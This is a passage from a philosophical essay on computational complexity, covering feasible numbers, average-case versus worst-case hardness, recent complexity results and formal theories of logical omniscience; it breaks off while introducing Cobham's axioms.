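The theorem about large boards thus implies nothing about the ordinary one. It also concerns a slightly different game, because its proof depends on games that can last for exponentially many moves. If the large boards keep some version of the tournament rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, the problem belongs to PSPACE, and nobody has proved that PSPACE contains anything outside P. Checkers also shows that a game can be hard on large boards and still be solved on the ordinary one. J. M. Robson proved that n by n checkers is as hard as n by n chess, but in 2007, after a project that had begun in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced a proof that the ordinary 8 by 8 game is a draw.

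Complexity theorists can sometimes prove a lower bound for one fixed input size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied a simple formal language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. They proved that any circuit that decides all statements of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, and would not fit into the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton. The bound also covers special tricks and lookup tables, since a lookup table is one kind of circuit. Such results are rare, and nobody has proved one for ordinary propositional logic.

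I doubt that the chess example is the right model for most philosophical purposes, because a chessboard has a fixed size, whereas a person acquires new beliefs all her life. Each time she does, it is a new question whether her beliefs are consistent. A theory that requires her to keep them consistent applies however many she has, so it makes sense to ask how the work of doing so grows with their number.

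### Feasible numbers and the heap

If feasibility is about actual resources, there should be a largest number of steps a person can carry out. Yet any particular limit looks absurd, because if she can carry out k steps, surely she can carry out k + 1. She can carry out zero steps, so repeating the inference implies that she can carry out 10⁴⁴. This is the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap.

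The same difficulty arises for *strict finitism*, the view that mathematics should deal only with numbers that someone could construct in practice. Michael Dummett argued in "Wang's Paradox" (1975) that the view is incoherent, because the feasible numbers would have to go on forever, since each has a feasible successor, and yet all be smaller than some number that is not feasible.

Rohit Parikh's work in 1971 made the idea of a feasible number look less hopeless. He added a predicate for "feasible" to ordinary arithmetic, with the axioms that 0 is feasible, that sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible, and that a certain enormous number is not. These axioms contradict each other, but Parikh proved that any derivation of the contradiction is enormously long, so a reasoner who only writes proofs of feasible length would never reach it.

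Walter Dean connects these ideas in "Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites" (2018). He interprets vague predicates in nonstandard models of weak arithmetic, which logicians devised to characterise feasible computation. These models contain extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers, so a predicate can hold of an initial stretch of the model that has no last member but does not include every element. On this account, a vague predicate has no sharp boundary, adding one to an element that satisfies it always gives another that does, and the logic remains classical.

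If Dean is right, "feasible" can be vague without being incoherent, and Dummett's argument gives no reason to drop it. Polynomial time has a similar structure, since composing two polynomials gives another polynomial, and 2ⁿ eventually outgrows them all. But both constructions are closed because they put the limit beyond every ordinary number. A human being's limit is an ordinary number, even if nobody can say which, so the worry about finite sizes remains. P is a precise substitute for a vague notion, and it is least reliable for claims about inputs of one particular length.

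### Hard cases and ordinary cases

Even at realistic sizes, the worst case may rarely occur. The classic example is the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 for planning problems such as allocating supplies. It was fast on nearly every problem people gave it. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which it takes about 2ⁿ steps, but planners kept using it. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later helped explain its speed in practice by showing that, after small random changes to the numbers in any instance, a version of the method takes only polynomially many steps on average.

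Programs for satisfiability have a similar history. Modern solvers guess a value for one letter and work out what it forces. If they reach a contradiction, they record a new condition that excludes the combination responsible, and then back up. In the earlier dinner example, Anna or Boris comes, Anna brings Clara, and Boris and Clara do not both come. If we add that Boris comes only if Anna does, a solver might start by guessing that Boris comes. Then Anna must come and Clara must stay away, which contradicts the condition that Anna brings Clara. The solver records "not Boris" and can then conclude, without another guess, that Anna and Clara come.

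Engineers use such solvers to check circuits and software, on formulas with up to millions of letters. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle a question in number theory, namely whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings of the numbers up to 7,825, but the computation took two days on 800 processors.

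The same solvers fail on problems that a child can answer. Suppose a formula states that each of 21 pigeons sits in one of 20 holes and that no two pigeons share a hole. The formula has 420 letters, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and it is unsatisfiable because there are more pigeons than holes. The basic solver has no means of counting them. When it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its run amounts to a proof by *resolution*, a rule that combines two brackets into a new one. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs for pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. His theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because it concerns only one method. Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that short proofs exist if the prover may introduce new letters as abbreviations.

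Which cases are hard depends partly on who is solving them, and hard cases can be common. If we generate clauses of three literals at random, with ten clauses for every variable, nearly every large formula is unsatisfiable. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that nearly all of these formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs of unsatisfiability.

For some problems one can even prove that the average case is as hard as the worst. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, with one product for each way of picking one entry from every row and every column. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. (If the entries are 1s and 0s that record who can do which job, the permanent is the number of ways to fill all the jobs.) Richard Lipton observed that we can compute the permanent of any table M from the permanents of random ones,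 if we do the arithmetic modulo a large enough prime:

1. Choose a random table R and form M + R, M + 2R and so on, up to M + (n + 1)R. Each of these, taken alone, is a completely random table.
2. The permanent of M + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so its values at those n + 1 points determine it.
3. Its value at t = 0 is the permanent of M.

So a method that works on all but a small enough fraction of random tables can be turned into one that works, with high probability, on every table.

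P ≠ NP alone gives no such guarantee about satisfiability. It would mean only that every fast method fails on some formulas, and as Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity, it could coexist with solvers and neural networks that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". The worst case does matter for a theory on which a reasoner believes all the consequences of her beliefs, because such a theory covers the pigeonhole formulas and everything harder. But to explain why people manage to keep their everyday beliefs roughly consistent, we need to know what those beliefs are like, and we can't learn that from a theorem about the worst case.

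### What is proved and what is conjectured

Some of the premises that philosophers borrow from complexity theory are theorems. One is P ≠ EXP, whose proof resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a program whose text is n symbols long answers "yes" within 2ⁿ steps when run on its own text. We can solve this problem in exponential time by running the program and counting its steps. Suppose a program Q solved it in polynomial time. We could then write a program D that runs Q on any text and gives the opposite answer. D also runs in polynomial time, so if we pad its text with enough idle comments, it finishes within 2ⁿ steps on that text. D then answers "yes" on its own text exactly when Q answers "no" on that text, so Q is wrong about D.

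Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any method for deciding which statements about the addition of whole numbers are true needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, where c is a positive constant. All the true statements follow from a short list of axioms and axiom schemes. But even if P equals NP, nobody who accepts those axioms can feasibly determine, for every statement, whether it follows from them.

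Propositional logic is different because testing consistency in it has not been proved intractable. P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXP. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of these classes must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. The claim that no tractable method tests beliefs for consistency therefore needs the qualification "unless P = NP". So do most of the other results that bear on epistemology, including those on how hard it is to approximate a probability. Whether P = NP was still an open question in early December 2026.

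Other conjectures were settled that autumn, and several proved false. The methods for 3-SAT refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi in 1999, which states that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input, and that the algorithm also counts the satisfying valuations. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof by late November.

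The new methods are still slower than any polynomial, and they don't carry over to NP as a whole. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the travelling salesman problem, for instance, reduces to 3-SAT, but the reduction adds too many letters. If n cities become something like n² letters, a method that is slightly better than exponential in the number of letters is far worse than the known methods, which take about 2ⁿ steps. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose using an older and weaker hypothesis instead. It is equivalent to the claim that no method for 3-SAT with n letters brings the exponent down to n^0.99, or to n raised to any other fixed power below 1. They show that researchers can still use this hypothesis to derive lower bounds for other problems in much the usual way.

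This mainly affects how philosophers word their claims. They could once follow most experts in saying that testing such formulas for consistency takes exponential time. Now they can defend only the weaker claim that it takes more than polynomial time, unless P = NP.

In the same month, an Anthropic model refuted two conjectures about problems in P, in work that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote up. *3SUM* is the problem of deciding whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero, and a simple method solves it in about n² steps. *All-pairs shortest paths* is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points of a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Many researchers had conjectured that no method could lower either exponent, but the model lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Even if the new method for 3SUM had no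 extra overhead, it would save less than 2 per cent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for it to halve the steps. Both problems were already tractable, so the results don't change anything philosophers had said about tractability.

Our trust in an expert consensus about hardness may change. Part of the case for P ≠ NP is that many able people have looked for fast methods and failed, and the same was true of these conjectures. Two years earlier, Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog *Computational Complexity*, had written a note on why he believed them, which he published there in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For P ≠ NP, he found the record of failure less persuasive than the Cook–Levin theorem, which shows that a fast method for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. The other conjectures had no such support. For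 3SUM, he could point only to some 15 or 20 problems that either all have fast methods or all lack them.

The conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths ruled out any improvement in the exponent, so a gain of 0.0008 was enough to refute one of them. Refuting P ≠ NP, by contrast, would require showing that an NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time. The autumn's results are some evidence that experts underestimate what undiscovered algorithms can do, but much weaker evidence that they are wrong about P ≠ NP.

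Not every bold conjecture failed. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow named some strong assumptions that nobody could be completely confident in. One was a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted. Another was the Unique Games Conjecture, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a proof of it among the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. According to the conjecture, for constraint systems of a certain type, it is NP-hard even to distinguish those in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints from those in which every assignment violates nearly all of them. For many problems, then, a reasoner who settles for a good approximation still faces an intractable task, unless P = NP.

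The result closest to P versus NP came on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that *VP ≠ VNP*. Leslie Valiant posed this question in the 1970s as an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. It concerns the permanent, a sum of products of entries in an n by n table (ad + bc in the two-by-two case). Giving the right half of those products a minus sign turns the permanent into the determinant (ad − bc), which a computer can find in polynomial time. Valiant asked whether the permanent can also be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and the proofs show that it can't. The better of the two bounds, which Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), is that the permanent needs at least 2 to the power c·(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some constant c. That eventually exceeds every polynomial, though if c is 1 it overtakes n¹⁰ only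 when n passes 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem is unconditional and covers every possible recipe of that kind. But a reasoner can do more than add and multiply. She can, for example, look at the individual digits of a number and treat different cases differently. Fortnow notes that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even the corresponding statement about ordinary logical circuits, which is itself weaker than what most people expect to be true of NP. Checking whether beliefs are consistent is a problem about "and", "or" and "not", and the new theorem doesn't change what we know about its difficulty.

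Experts disagree about how near a proof of P ≠ NP is. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent, compared with 97 before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted and 95 just after. Within hours he learned of a proof that the best exponent for multiplying matrices is exactly 9/4. He had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far". Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December, doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm and we have no real understanding of what algorithms can do.

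If Aaronson is right, philosophers may soon be able to drop the qualification "unless P = NP". They would still have to ask at what input length the bound starts to constrain a reasoner. A proof with a bound like the one for the permanent would settle the mathematical question but put no limit on a reasoner with a few thousand beliefs.

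## Logical omniscience in formal theories of knowledge

In most formal theories of knowledge, anyone who knows a set of axioms also knows every theorem that follows from them. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. These theories descend from *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), in which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed a logic for statements of the form "she knows that such-and-such". Hintikka himself noticed that his logic had this consequence.

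### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

A *possible world* is a complete way things might be. In propositional logic, we can treat it as a valuation. A person's information rules out some worlds and leaves others open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the standard definition of knowledge, on which she knows φ (written Kφ) exactly when φ is true in every world she considers possible given her information.

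The host from the earlier dinner example knows only her three conditions: Anna or Boris comes, Anna brings Clara, and Boris and Clara do not both come. Three guests give eight possible worlds, and the conditions rule out all but two. In one, Anna and Clara come without Boris, and in the other, Boris comes alone. Either Boris or Clara comes in each of these worlds, so the host knows that one of them will come. She doesn't know that Clara will come, because Clara is absent in one of the worlds. If Anna now accepts, the host can discard the world in which Boris comes alone, and she then knows the whole guest list.

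Omniscience follows from the definition in a few steps:

1. Suppose the host knows φ₁, φ₂ and so on up to φₙ, and that ψ follows from them.
2. By the definition of knowledge, φ₁ to φₙ are all true in every world she considers possible.
3. By the definition of "follows", ψ is true in every world in which φ₁ to φₙ are all true.
4. So ψ is true in every world she considers possible, which means that she knows ψ.

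The length of the proof of ψ makes no difference, and the host doesn't have to do any reasoning. With three guests, this result is harmless. With sixty guests and a few hundred conditions, she would know immediately whether Clara has to come, which she couldn't work out with a truth table in reasonable time. *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) gives the usual examples: an omniscient agent who knows the rules of chess also knows a strategy that never loses, if there is one, and an agent who knows the product of two very large primes also knows both primes.

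The most widely used version of the logic, called S5, adds that the actual world is always among those she considers possible, so she knows only truths. It also implies that she knows what she does and doesn't know. If she doesn't know that Clara is coming, for example, she knows that she doesn't. But to establish this, she would have to find the world in which Boris comes alone, which in general means solving the satisfiability problem.

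One response is to keep the definition but reinterpret K, so that Kφ means that φ is implicit in the agent's information, whether or not she could ever extract it. Implicit information is reasonable to study, but it isn't knowledge in the ordinary sense. An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message may well have information that determines its contents, but the sender relies on him not knowing what it says.

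### Three properties that make up omniscience

Under the definition, the host knows every logical truth. Her knowledge is also closed under known implication, so if she knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, she knows ψ. Finally, it is closed under logical equivalence, so if φ and ψ are true in exactly the same worlds, she knows both or neither.

Knowing every logical truth is clearly beyond us, since testing propositional validity is coNP-complete. Closure under known implication means that someone who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. Each such step is easy. If a host knows that Anna is coming and that Anna is bringing Clara, but doesn't know whether Clara is coming, we suspect she isn't paying attention. Repeating this step is enough to prove every valid propositional formula from simple axioms. A standard textbook system has a few axiom patterns, which anyone can learn to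 recognise, and its only rule derives ψ from φ and "φ implies ψ". A person who knows all instances of the patterns, and whose knowledge is closed under known implication, therefore knows every valid formula.

Artemov and Kuznets conclude that sorting inferences into those a rational agent makes and those she may miss can't solve the problem of logical omniscience, because hard inferences are made up of easy ones. As in the paradox of the heap, one more step is always feasible but a trillion steps are not, so any solution has to take the number of steps into account.

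Closure under equivalence can hold without the other two properties. In the semantics that Richard Montague and Dana Scott devised, a person knows certain sets of worlds, and she can know φ and "φ implies ψ" without knowing ψ. But all valid formulas are true in the same set of worlds, namely all of them, so if she knows that it will either rain or not rain, she knows every valid formula, however complicated. She also can't be like the person Robert Stalnaker describes, who can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but can't name the prime factors of 1591.

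Logical omniscience has several parts, so a theory can keep some and drop others. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes a solution as a balance between how far we idealise agents and which logical abilities we want them to have.

### How hard the logics themselves are

Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that satisfiability in S5 is NP-complete for one agent. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in 1985 that it is PSPACE-complete for two or more. For one agent, every satisfiable formula has a small model. Each claim that the agent doesn't know something needs one world in which that thing is false, so a formula that mentions the agent's knowledge m times needs at most m + 1 worlds, and a list of those worlds is a certificate that we can check quickly. With two agents, Alice may be unsure what Bob thinks she considers possible, and so on, and a formula can force the number of worlds to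 double with each layer of nesting. A machine can still explore these layers one branch at a time, so polynomial memory is enough.

These results measure the work of someone reasoning about the agents from outside. The host's own work depends on the form of her information. If she had a list of all the worlds she considers possible, she could test a statement by checking it in each one, but with sixty guests and no conditions the list would have more than a billion billion entries. A set of conditions might fit on a page, but working out what follows from it is coNP-complete, even if none of the conditions mentions knowledge. The possible-worlds model avoids this work only because the modeller supplies the worlds.

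### Four repairs and one prime number

Most logicians who want to avoid omniscience change the definition of Kφ. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Pucella, compares four ways of doing this. In one example, Alice doesn't know whether a certain number is prime. Suppose the number is 7,919, which is prime. Alice could establish this by dividing it by each of the 23 primes below 89, but she hasn't. On the standard definition, she still knows that it is prime, because a prime number is prime in every possible world.

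The simplest repair is to replace the worlds with a list of the sentences Alice knows, which leaves out "7,919 is prime". Such a list can describe her case correctly, or any other. But it could also include "Anna and Clara are coming" and omit "Anna is coming". And we have to know what Alice knows before we can write the list, so we can't use it to find out.

In awareness logic, Alice knows φ if φ is true in every world she considers possible and she is aware of φ. This works well for someone who has never thought of a possibility, such as a host who has never heard of Boris, and economists mostly use it for such cases. Alice, however, has thought about whether 7,919 is prime, and she thinks it might be composite. We can stipulate that she is "unaware" of the sentence in a technical sense, but the number is still prime in every world in the model, so the model doesn't represent her as thinking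 that it might not be.

Halpern and Pucella find impossible worlds the most natural way to describe Alice, who doesn't know whether 7,919 is prime. Hintikka defended this approach in 1975, using models that Veikko Rantala had devised. Alice considers two worlds possible, one where 7,919 is prime and one where it is composite, although the second couldn't exist. The model then represents her uncertainty correctly, but it is hard to say which impossible worlds to include. If 7,919 is composite in some world, it should have factors there, yet a single multiplication would rule out any factors we proposed. Halpern and Pucella reply that Alice doesn't look at the world closely. That is plausible, but how closely she looks depends on how much work she does, which the model doesn't specify.

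In 1994, Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed *algorithmic knowledge*, which explicitly models the computation an agent uses to work out what is true. Alice knows φ exactly when her algorithm outputs "Yes" for φ, so the model predicts the limits of her knowledge from those of her algorithm. The algorithm can also output "No" or "?". Suppose it tries the ten smallest primes as divisors and then stops. For "7,917 is prime" it finds the factor 3 and outputs "No". For "7,919 is prime" it finds no factor and outputs "?", so Alice doesn't know whether 7,919 is prime. For "907 is prime" it outputs "Yes", because any composite number below 961 has a prime factor no larger than 29, the tenth prime.

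This repair requires us to know which algorithm someone uses, and for most people and most questions we don't. It suits computer security better, where researchers commonly assume an eavesdropper who can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys he has but can't break a cipher. Halpern and Pucella also object that "Alice knows that 7,919 is prime" would now mean that she knows it by one particular test. And the definition puts no limit on running time, so an algorithm that works through complete truth tables would make her omniscient about propositional logic again.

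For any finite list of sentences, each of the four repairs allows a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences, provided she need not consider any logically possible world possible. So no general principle about knowledge holds in every model, not even that someone who knows "φ and ψ" knows φ. The repairs differ once she must consider at least one such world possible. They also differ when probabilities are added, because impossible worlds allow her to give two equivalent sentences different probabilities and the awareness approach does not.

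### Omniscience as a matter of proof length

Artemov and Kuznets object that each of these repairs only admits or excludes a sentence, and they propose measuring difficulty instead. They compare the length of a theorem's proof with the length of the statement that somebody knows the theorem. The bare statement "Fermat's Last Theorem is known" doesn't help anyone else to know the theorem, but a statement that also contains a computer-checkable proof, such as the one for the theorem that four colours are enough for any map, gives all the help needed.

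They apply two tests to a formal system. Let A be any statement of the form "F is known" that is valid in the system, and let |A| be its length.

- The system passes the weak test if there is a polynomial P such that F always has a proof no longer than P(|A|).
- It passes the strong test if a polynomial-time algorithm can construct a proof of F when given A.

The usual logics of knowledge fail both the weak and the strong test, assuming NP ≠ coNP and P ≠ NP. In these logics, KF is valid exactly when F is, and KF is only one symbol longer than F. If such a logic passed the weak test, every valid F would have a proof of length polynomial in the length of F. That proof would be a certificate of validity, so validity would be in NP. Since validity is coNP-complete, NP would then equal coNP. If the logic passed the strong test, we could also find the proofs in polynomial time, and P would equal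 NP.

*Justification logic*, which Artemov introduced in 1995, replaces "F is known" with "t is a reason for F", written t:F. Reasons can be combined. If s is the host's reason for thinking that Anna, if she comes, will bring Clara, and t is the host's reason for thinking that Anna is coming, then s·t is a reason for thinking that Clara is coming. The reason for a conclusion reached in many steps therefore records those steps. In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009), Artemov and Kuznets proved that several such logics pass the strong test if the statement also lists the axioms on which the reason relies.

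However, these statements can be very long. Unless NP = coNP, some valid formulas have no reason of polynomial length. Every valid formula has a reason of some length, so an agent who could use reasons of any length would be as omniscient as before. Passing the test also does not make it easier to find a reason for F when we have only F. The test establishes that a description of someone's knowledge contains enough to make that knowledge feasible. To decide whether Alice knows a theorem, we would still have to ask whether she has a reason for it that she can use.

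### Limits on the depth of reasoning

Another approach is to limit how far an agent reasons. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering's *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018) studies a logic that divides beliefs into levels. At level 0, the host in the dinner example believes what her conditions state outright and what she can infer by ruling out alternatives, such as "Boris" from "Anna or Boris" and "not Anna". She believes φ at level 1 if, for some question, she believes φ at level 0 whichever answer she supposes. Each further level allows one more question. She believes at level 1 that Boris or Clara is coming, by asking whether Anna comes. If Anna comes, so does Clara, and if not, Boris does.

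This reasoning is tractable at any fixed level k. The known procedure takes about 2ᵏ·nᵏ⁺³ steps, where n is the combined length of the conditions and the query. If n = 100 and a computer performs a billion steps a second, then, ignoring constant factors, level 1 takes a fifth of a second, level 3 about two hours and level 5 about ten years. Low levels may often be enough, as they were in experiments with Sudoku and Minesweeper.

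If the level is part of the input, however, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. That is surprising, because reasoning with no limit at all is only coNP-complete. A reasoner with no limit can simply go through every case, but one with a limited number of questions has to choose them well. Suppose the host has these conditions for a second dinner:

- Dora, Emil or Greta comes.
- If Emil comes, so does Dora or Greta.
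- If Dora comes, so does Fritz or Greta.
- If Dora and Fritz both come, so does Greta.

It follows that Greta comes, and two questions are enough to show it if the host chooses them well. She can ask about Dora first, then about Fritz if Dora comes or about Emil if Dora doesn't. But if she asks about Emil first and Dora second, she needs a third question if Dora comes. To find out whether k questions are enough, we must check whether there is a first question such that, for every answer, there is a second question, and so on, as when working out whether a chess player can force a win.

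This doesn't make the reasoning infeasible for a host who stays at level 2. The hard problem is to determine whether an arbitrary budget is large enough for an arbitrary set of conditions. It resembles what Morton called the metaresource catch, because deciding how best to use a limited resource can itself require more of the resource than is available.

Limiting the level also prevents the host from making some easy inferences. At level 1 she believes that Dora or Greta is coming, by asking about Emil. She also believes that if Dora comes, Greta does, by asking about Fritz. But she doesn't believe that Greta is coming, although this follows from those two beliefs in a single step. She would need to write them down as new conditions before she could use them together.

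*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) instead limits how many layers of "she knows that he knows that..." an agent can handle. Its example is a puzzle in which several children have mud on their foreheads and each can see only the others' foreheads. A parent announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if she is muddy herself. With k muddy children, a child needs a depth of at least k − 1 to work this out. This kind of limit leaves the computational problem in place, because a child's knowledge is still closed under known implication within her depth. A child of depth 0 can't know anything about what her sister knows, but she knows every propositional consequence of her own knowledge.

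*Knowledge on a Budget* (2026), by Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, considers the resources needed to get evidence. Each piece of evidence has budgets of time, memory or energy that are sufficient to observe it, and the logic can express what an agent can observe on a given budget. But the evidence is still a set of possible worlds, so a budget that covers one statement presumably covers every equivalent statement. Artemov and Kuznets made a similar complaint about an earlier logic of resources, in which whatever is enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe is also enough to avoid losing at chess.

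### Easy consequences that people miss

People also fail to see consequences that take almost no computation. In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is the A and the 7, but in Wason's early studies fewer than one person in ten gave it. Adults also lose at tic-tac-toe, although it has only about 5,500 positions and a strategy that anyone can memorise. Alice's 23 divisions are another example, since they would take her a few minutes.

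Complexity theory can't explain why people fall short of logical omniscience on tiny problems, since it is about how the computing resources a problem requires grow with its size. Perhaps people fall short simply because they are careless, and complexity has little to do with it.

Carelessness only partly explains why people fall short of logical omniscience, since even a careful person with plenty of paper would not come close. An adult who learns the strategy for tic-tac-toe stops losing, but generations of experts have studied chess without finding a strategy that provably never loses. Similarly, in propositional logic, someone who slows down can solve Wason's puzzle, but slowing down doesn't help with an arbitrary formula of two hundred propositional letters.

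So we need more than one explanation. Halpern and Pucella trace failures of omniscience to three sources: not having thought of something, not being able to compute it, and misunderstanding the situation. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate in one move can compute it but hasn't thought of it, so awareness logic describes her better than any limit on running time. The second dinner is harder to classify. It has few conditions and a short proof, but many people would lose track of what they were supposing before they got to Greta. For them, the difficulty is the number of suppositions they have to keep in mind at once.

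## Knowledge as having an efficient method

Stalnaker uses an example to test the idea that a person knows whatever information she can access with little enough effort. The person in his example can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, perhaps by calculating (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9, but she can't name the prime factors of 1591. Suppose we set the limit on effort so that she can answer the question about the product but not the one about the factors. The two answers have the same content, apart from the fact that 43 and 37 are prime, which she also knows. Whether the information falls within the limit therefore depends on which question we ask, and we still can't say whether she knows the factors.

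The possible-worlds account can't separate the two answers either, since both are true in every world. Aaronson suggests that the problem comes from looking at one answer at a time. Someone who asks "Do you know Spanish?" or "Do you know the rules of bridge?" wants to know whether you have a method for handling a large, perhaps unlimited, range of cases, not whether you know a particular statement, and it is natural to add "in a reasonable amount of time". He proposes that much of our knowledge is like this, including knowledge that we use only to answer factual questions. The person in Stalnaker's example has a fast method for answering questions of the form "Is x × y = z?" but not "What are the prime factors of z?", which isn't puzzling because factoring, as far as anyone can tell, is much harder than multiplying.

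The proposal also covers facts that a person has never considered. You have probably never thought about whether 83,190 is composite, but you can agree at once that it is. A four-year-old doesn't understand the statement that addition is commutative, but she can correctly answer that reordering a pile of books wouldn't make it taller. Aaronson describes her as having a method that outputs "true" for any particular statement of the form x + y = y + x, but no method for statements about all numbers.

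This account fits Stalnaker's own number, 1591, less well. Anyone who can divide can factor it by trying the primes in order, since the twelfth, 37, works. So the person does have a method for factoring four-digit numbers, which takes her a few minutes. Aaronson's contrast appears only with numbers of a few hundred digits, which a patient person can multiply but nobody can factor. For 1591 the difference is between seconds and minutes, and how fast the two methods slow down on longer numbers doesn't explain it.

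### The first prime after the largest known prime

In October 2024, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS, 2024) announced that one of its volunteers, Luke Durant, had found the largest known prime number, 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1, which has 41,024,320 decimal digits. *The Largest Known Primes* (1994), a list that Prime Pages keeps up to date, still ranked it first in July 2026.

The prime 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1 counts as "known", although few people have seen its digits, which would fill about 14,000 pages. Aaronson considers the answer that it is known because the expression picks out exactly one number and somebody has proved that number prime. By that standard, anyone could break the record by writing "the first prime larger than 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1", which also picks out exactly one number and is prime by definition. Nobody would accept that as a new record, even though a program that tests one candidate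 after another is certain to find the number, since Chebyshev proved that there is always a prime between N and 2N.

Aaronson's explanation again depends on whether we have an efficient method. We have a method that takes any k and outputs the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. (In binary, the number is k ones.) We have no method proved to be comparably efficient for finding the first prime after 2ᵏ − 1. Testing one candidate takes polynomial time, but we may have to test a great many. The best proved bound on the gap after a prime p is about p^0.525, or 2^(0.525n) if p has n binary digits, which is exponential in n.

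The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, implies a slightly better bound of about n·2^(n/2). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The better bound is therefore now a theorem, but it is still exponential. For the record prime, it allows a gap whose length would have about twenty million digits.

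The true gap is almost certainly far shorter. The prime number theorem, explained in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), implies that roughly one number in 94 million in that region is prime. Harald Cramér conjectured in 1936 that the gap after p is at most some constant times (log p)², which is polynomial in n. According to *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026), a search through all primes up to 4 × 10¹⁸ found no gap larger than about 0.92 times (log p)².

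A proof of Cramér's conjecture would make "the first prime larger than 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1" a known prime by Aaronson's criterion. Nobody had proved it by November 2026, when Pavlenkov (2026) treated it as open in *Cramér's Conjecture and Beurling's Conjecture Are Incompatible*. The year's advances on large gaps, which *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (2026) surveys, show that some gaps must be long, whereas the conjecture limits how long they can be. The new proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help much, because even with the hypothesis, nobody can show that gaps stay below p^δ for every positive δ (*Weakening the Legendre Conjecture*, 2026).

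Becoming known in this sense would not make the number's digits practical to compute. If the AKS test takes n⁶ steps, running it once on a number this long would take about 6 × 10⁴⁸ steps. Aaronson can accept that, since given a proof that 2ᵏ − 1 is prime, he would call it a known prime even if it had too many digits for the Earth to store.

More strangely, a proof of Cramér's conjecture would change the verdict without giving anyone a new method. If the conjecture is true, testing candidates one after another already takes polynomial time, and we only lack a proof that it does. So Aaronson's criterion depends on what we know about a method as well as on whether we have one.

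### Cobham's axioms

A person who knows how to compute f(x) and g(x) efficiently presumably also knows how to compute f(x) + g(x) efficiently. A few rules like this might together imply that an agent can efficiently compute anything, just as a few harmless-looking closure rules in the logics of knowledge together imply omniscience.

They don't, and Cobham's work of 1965 explains why. He characterised the efficiently computable functions by axioms that mention neither machines nor running times. In the version that Aaronson gives, all functions are from whole numbers to whole numbers, and |x| stands for the number of binary digits in x:

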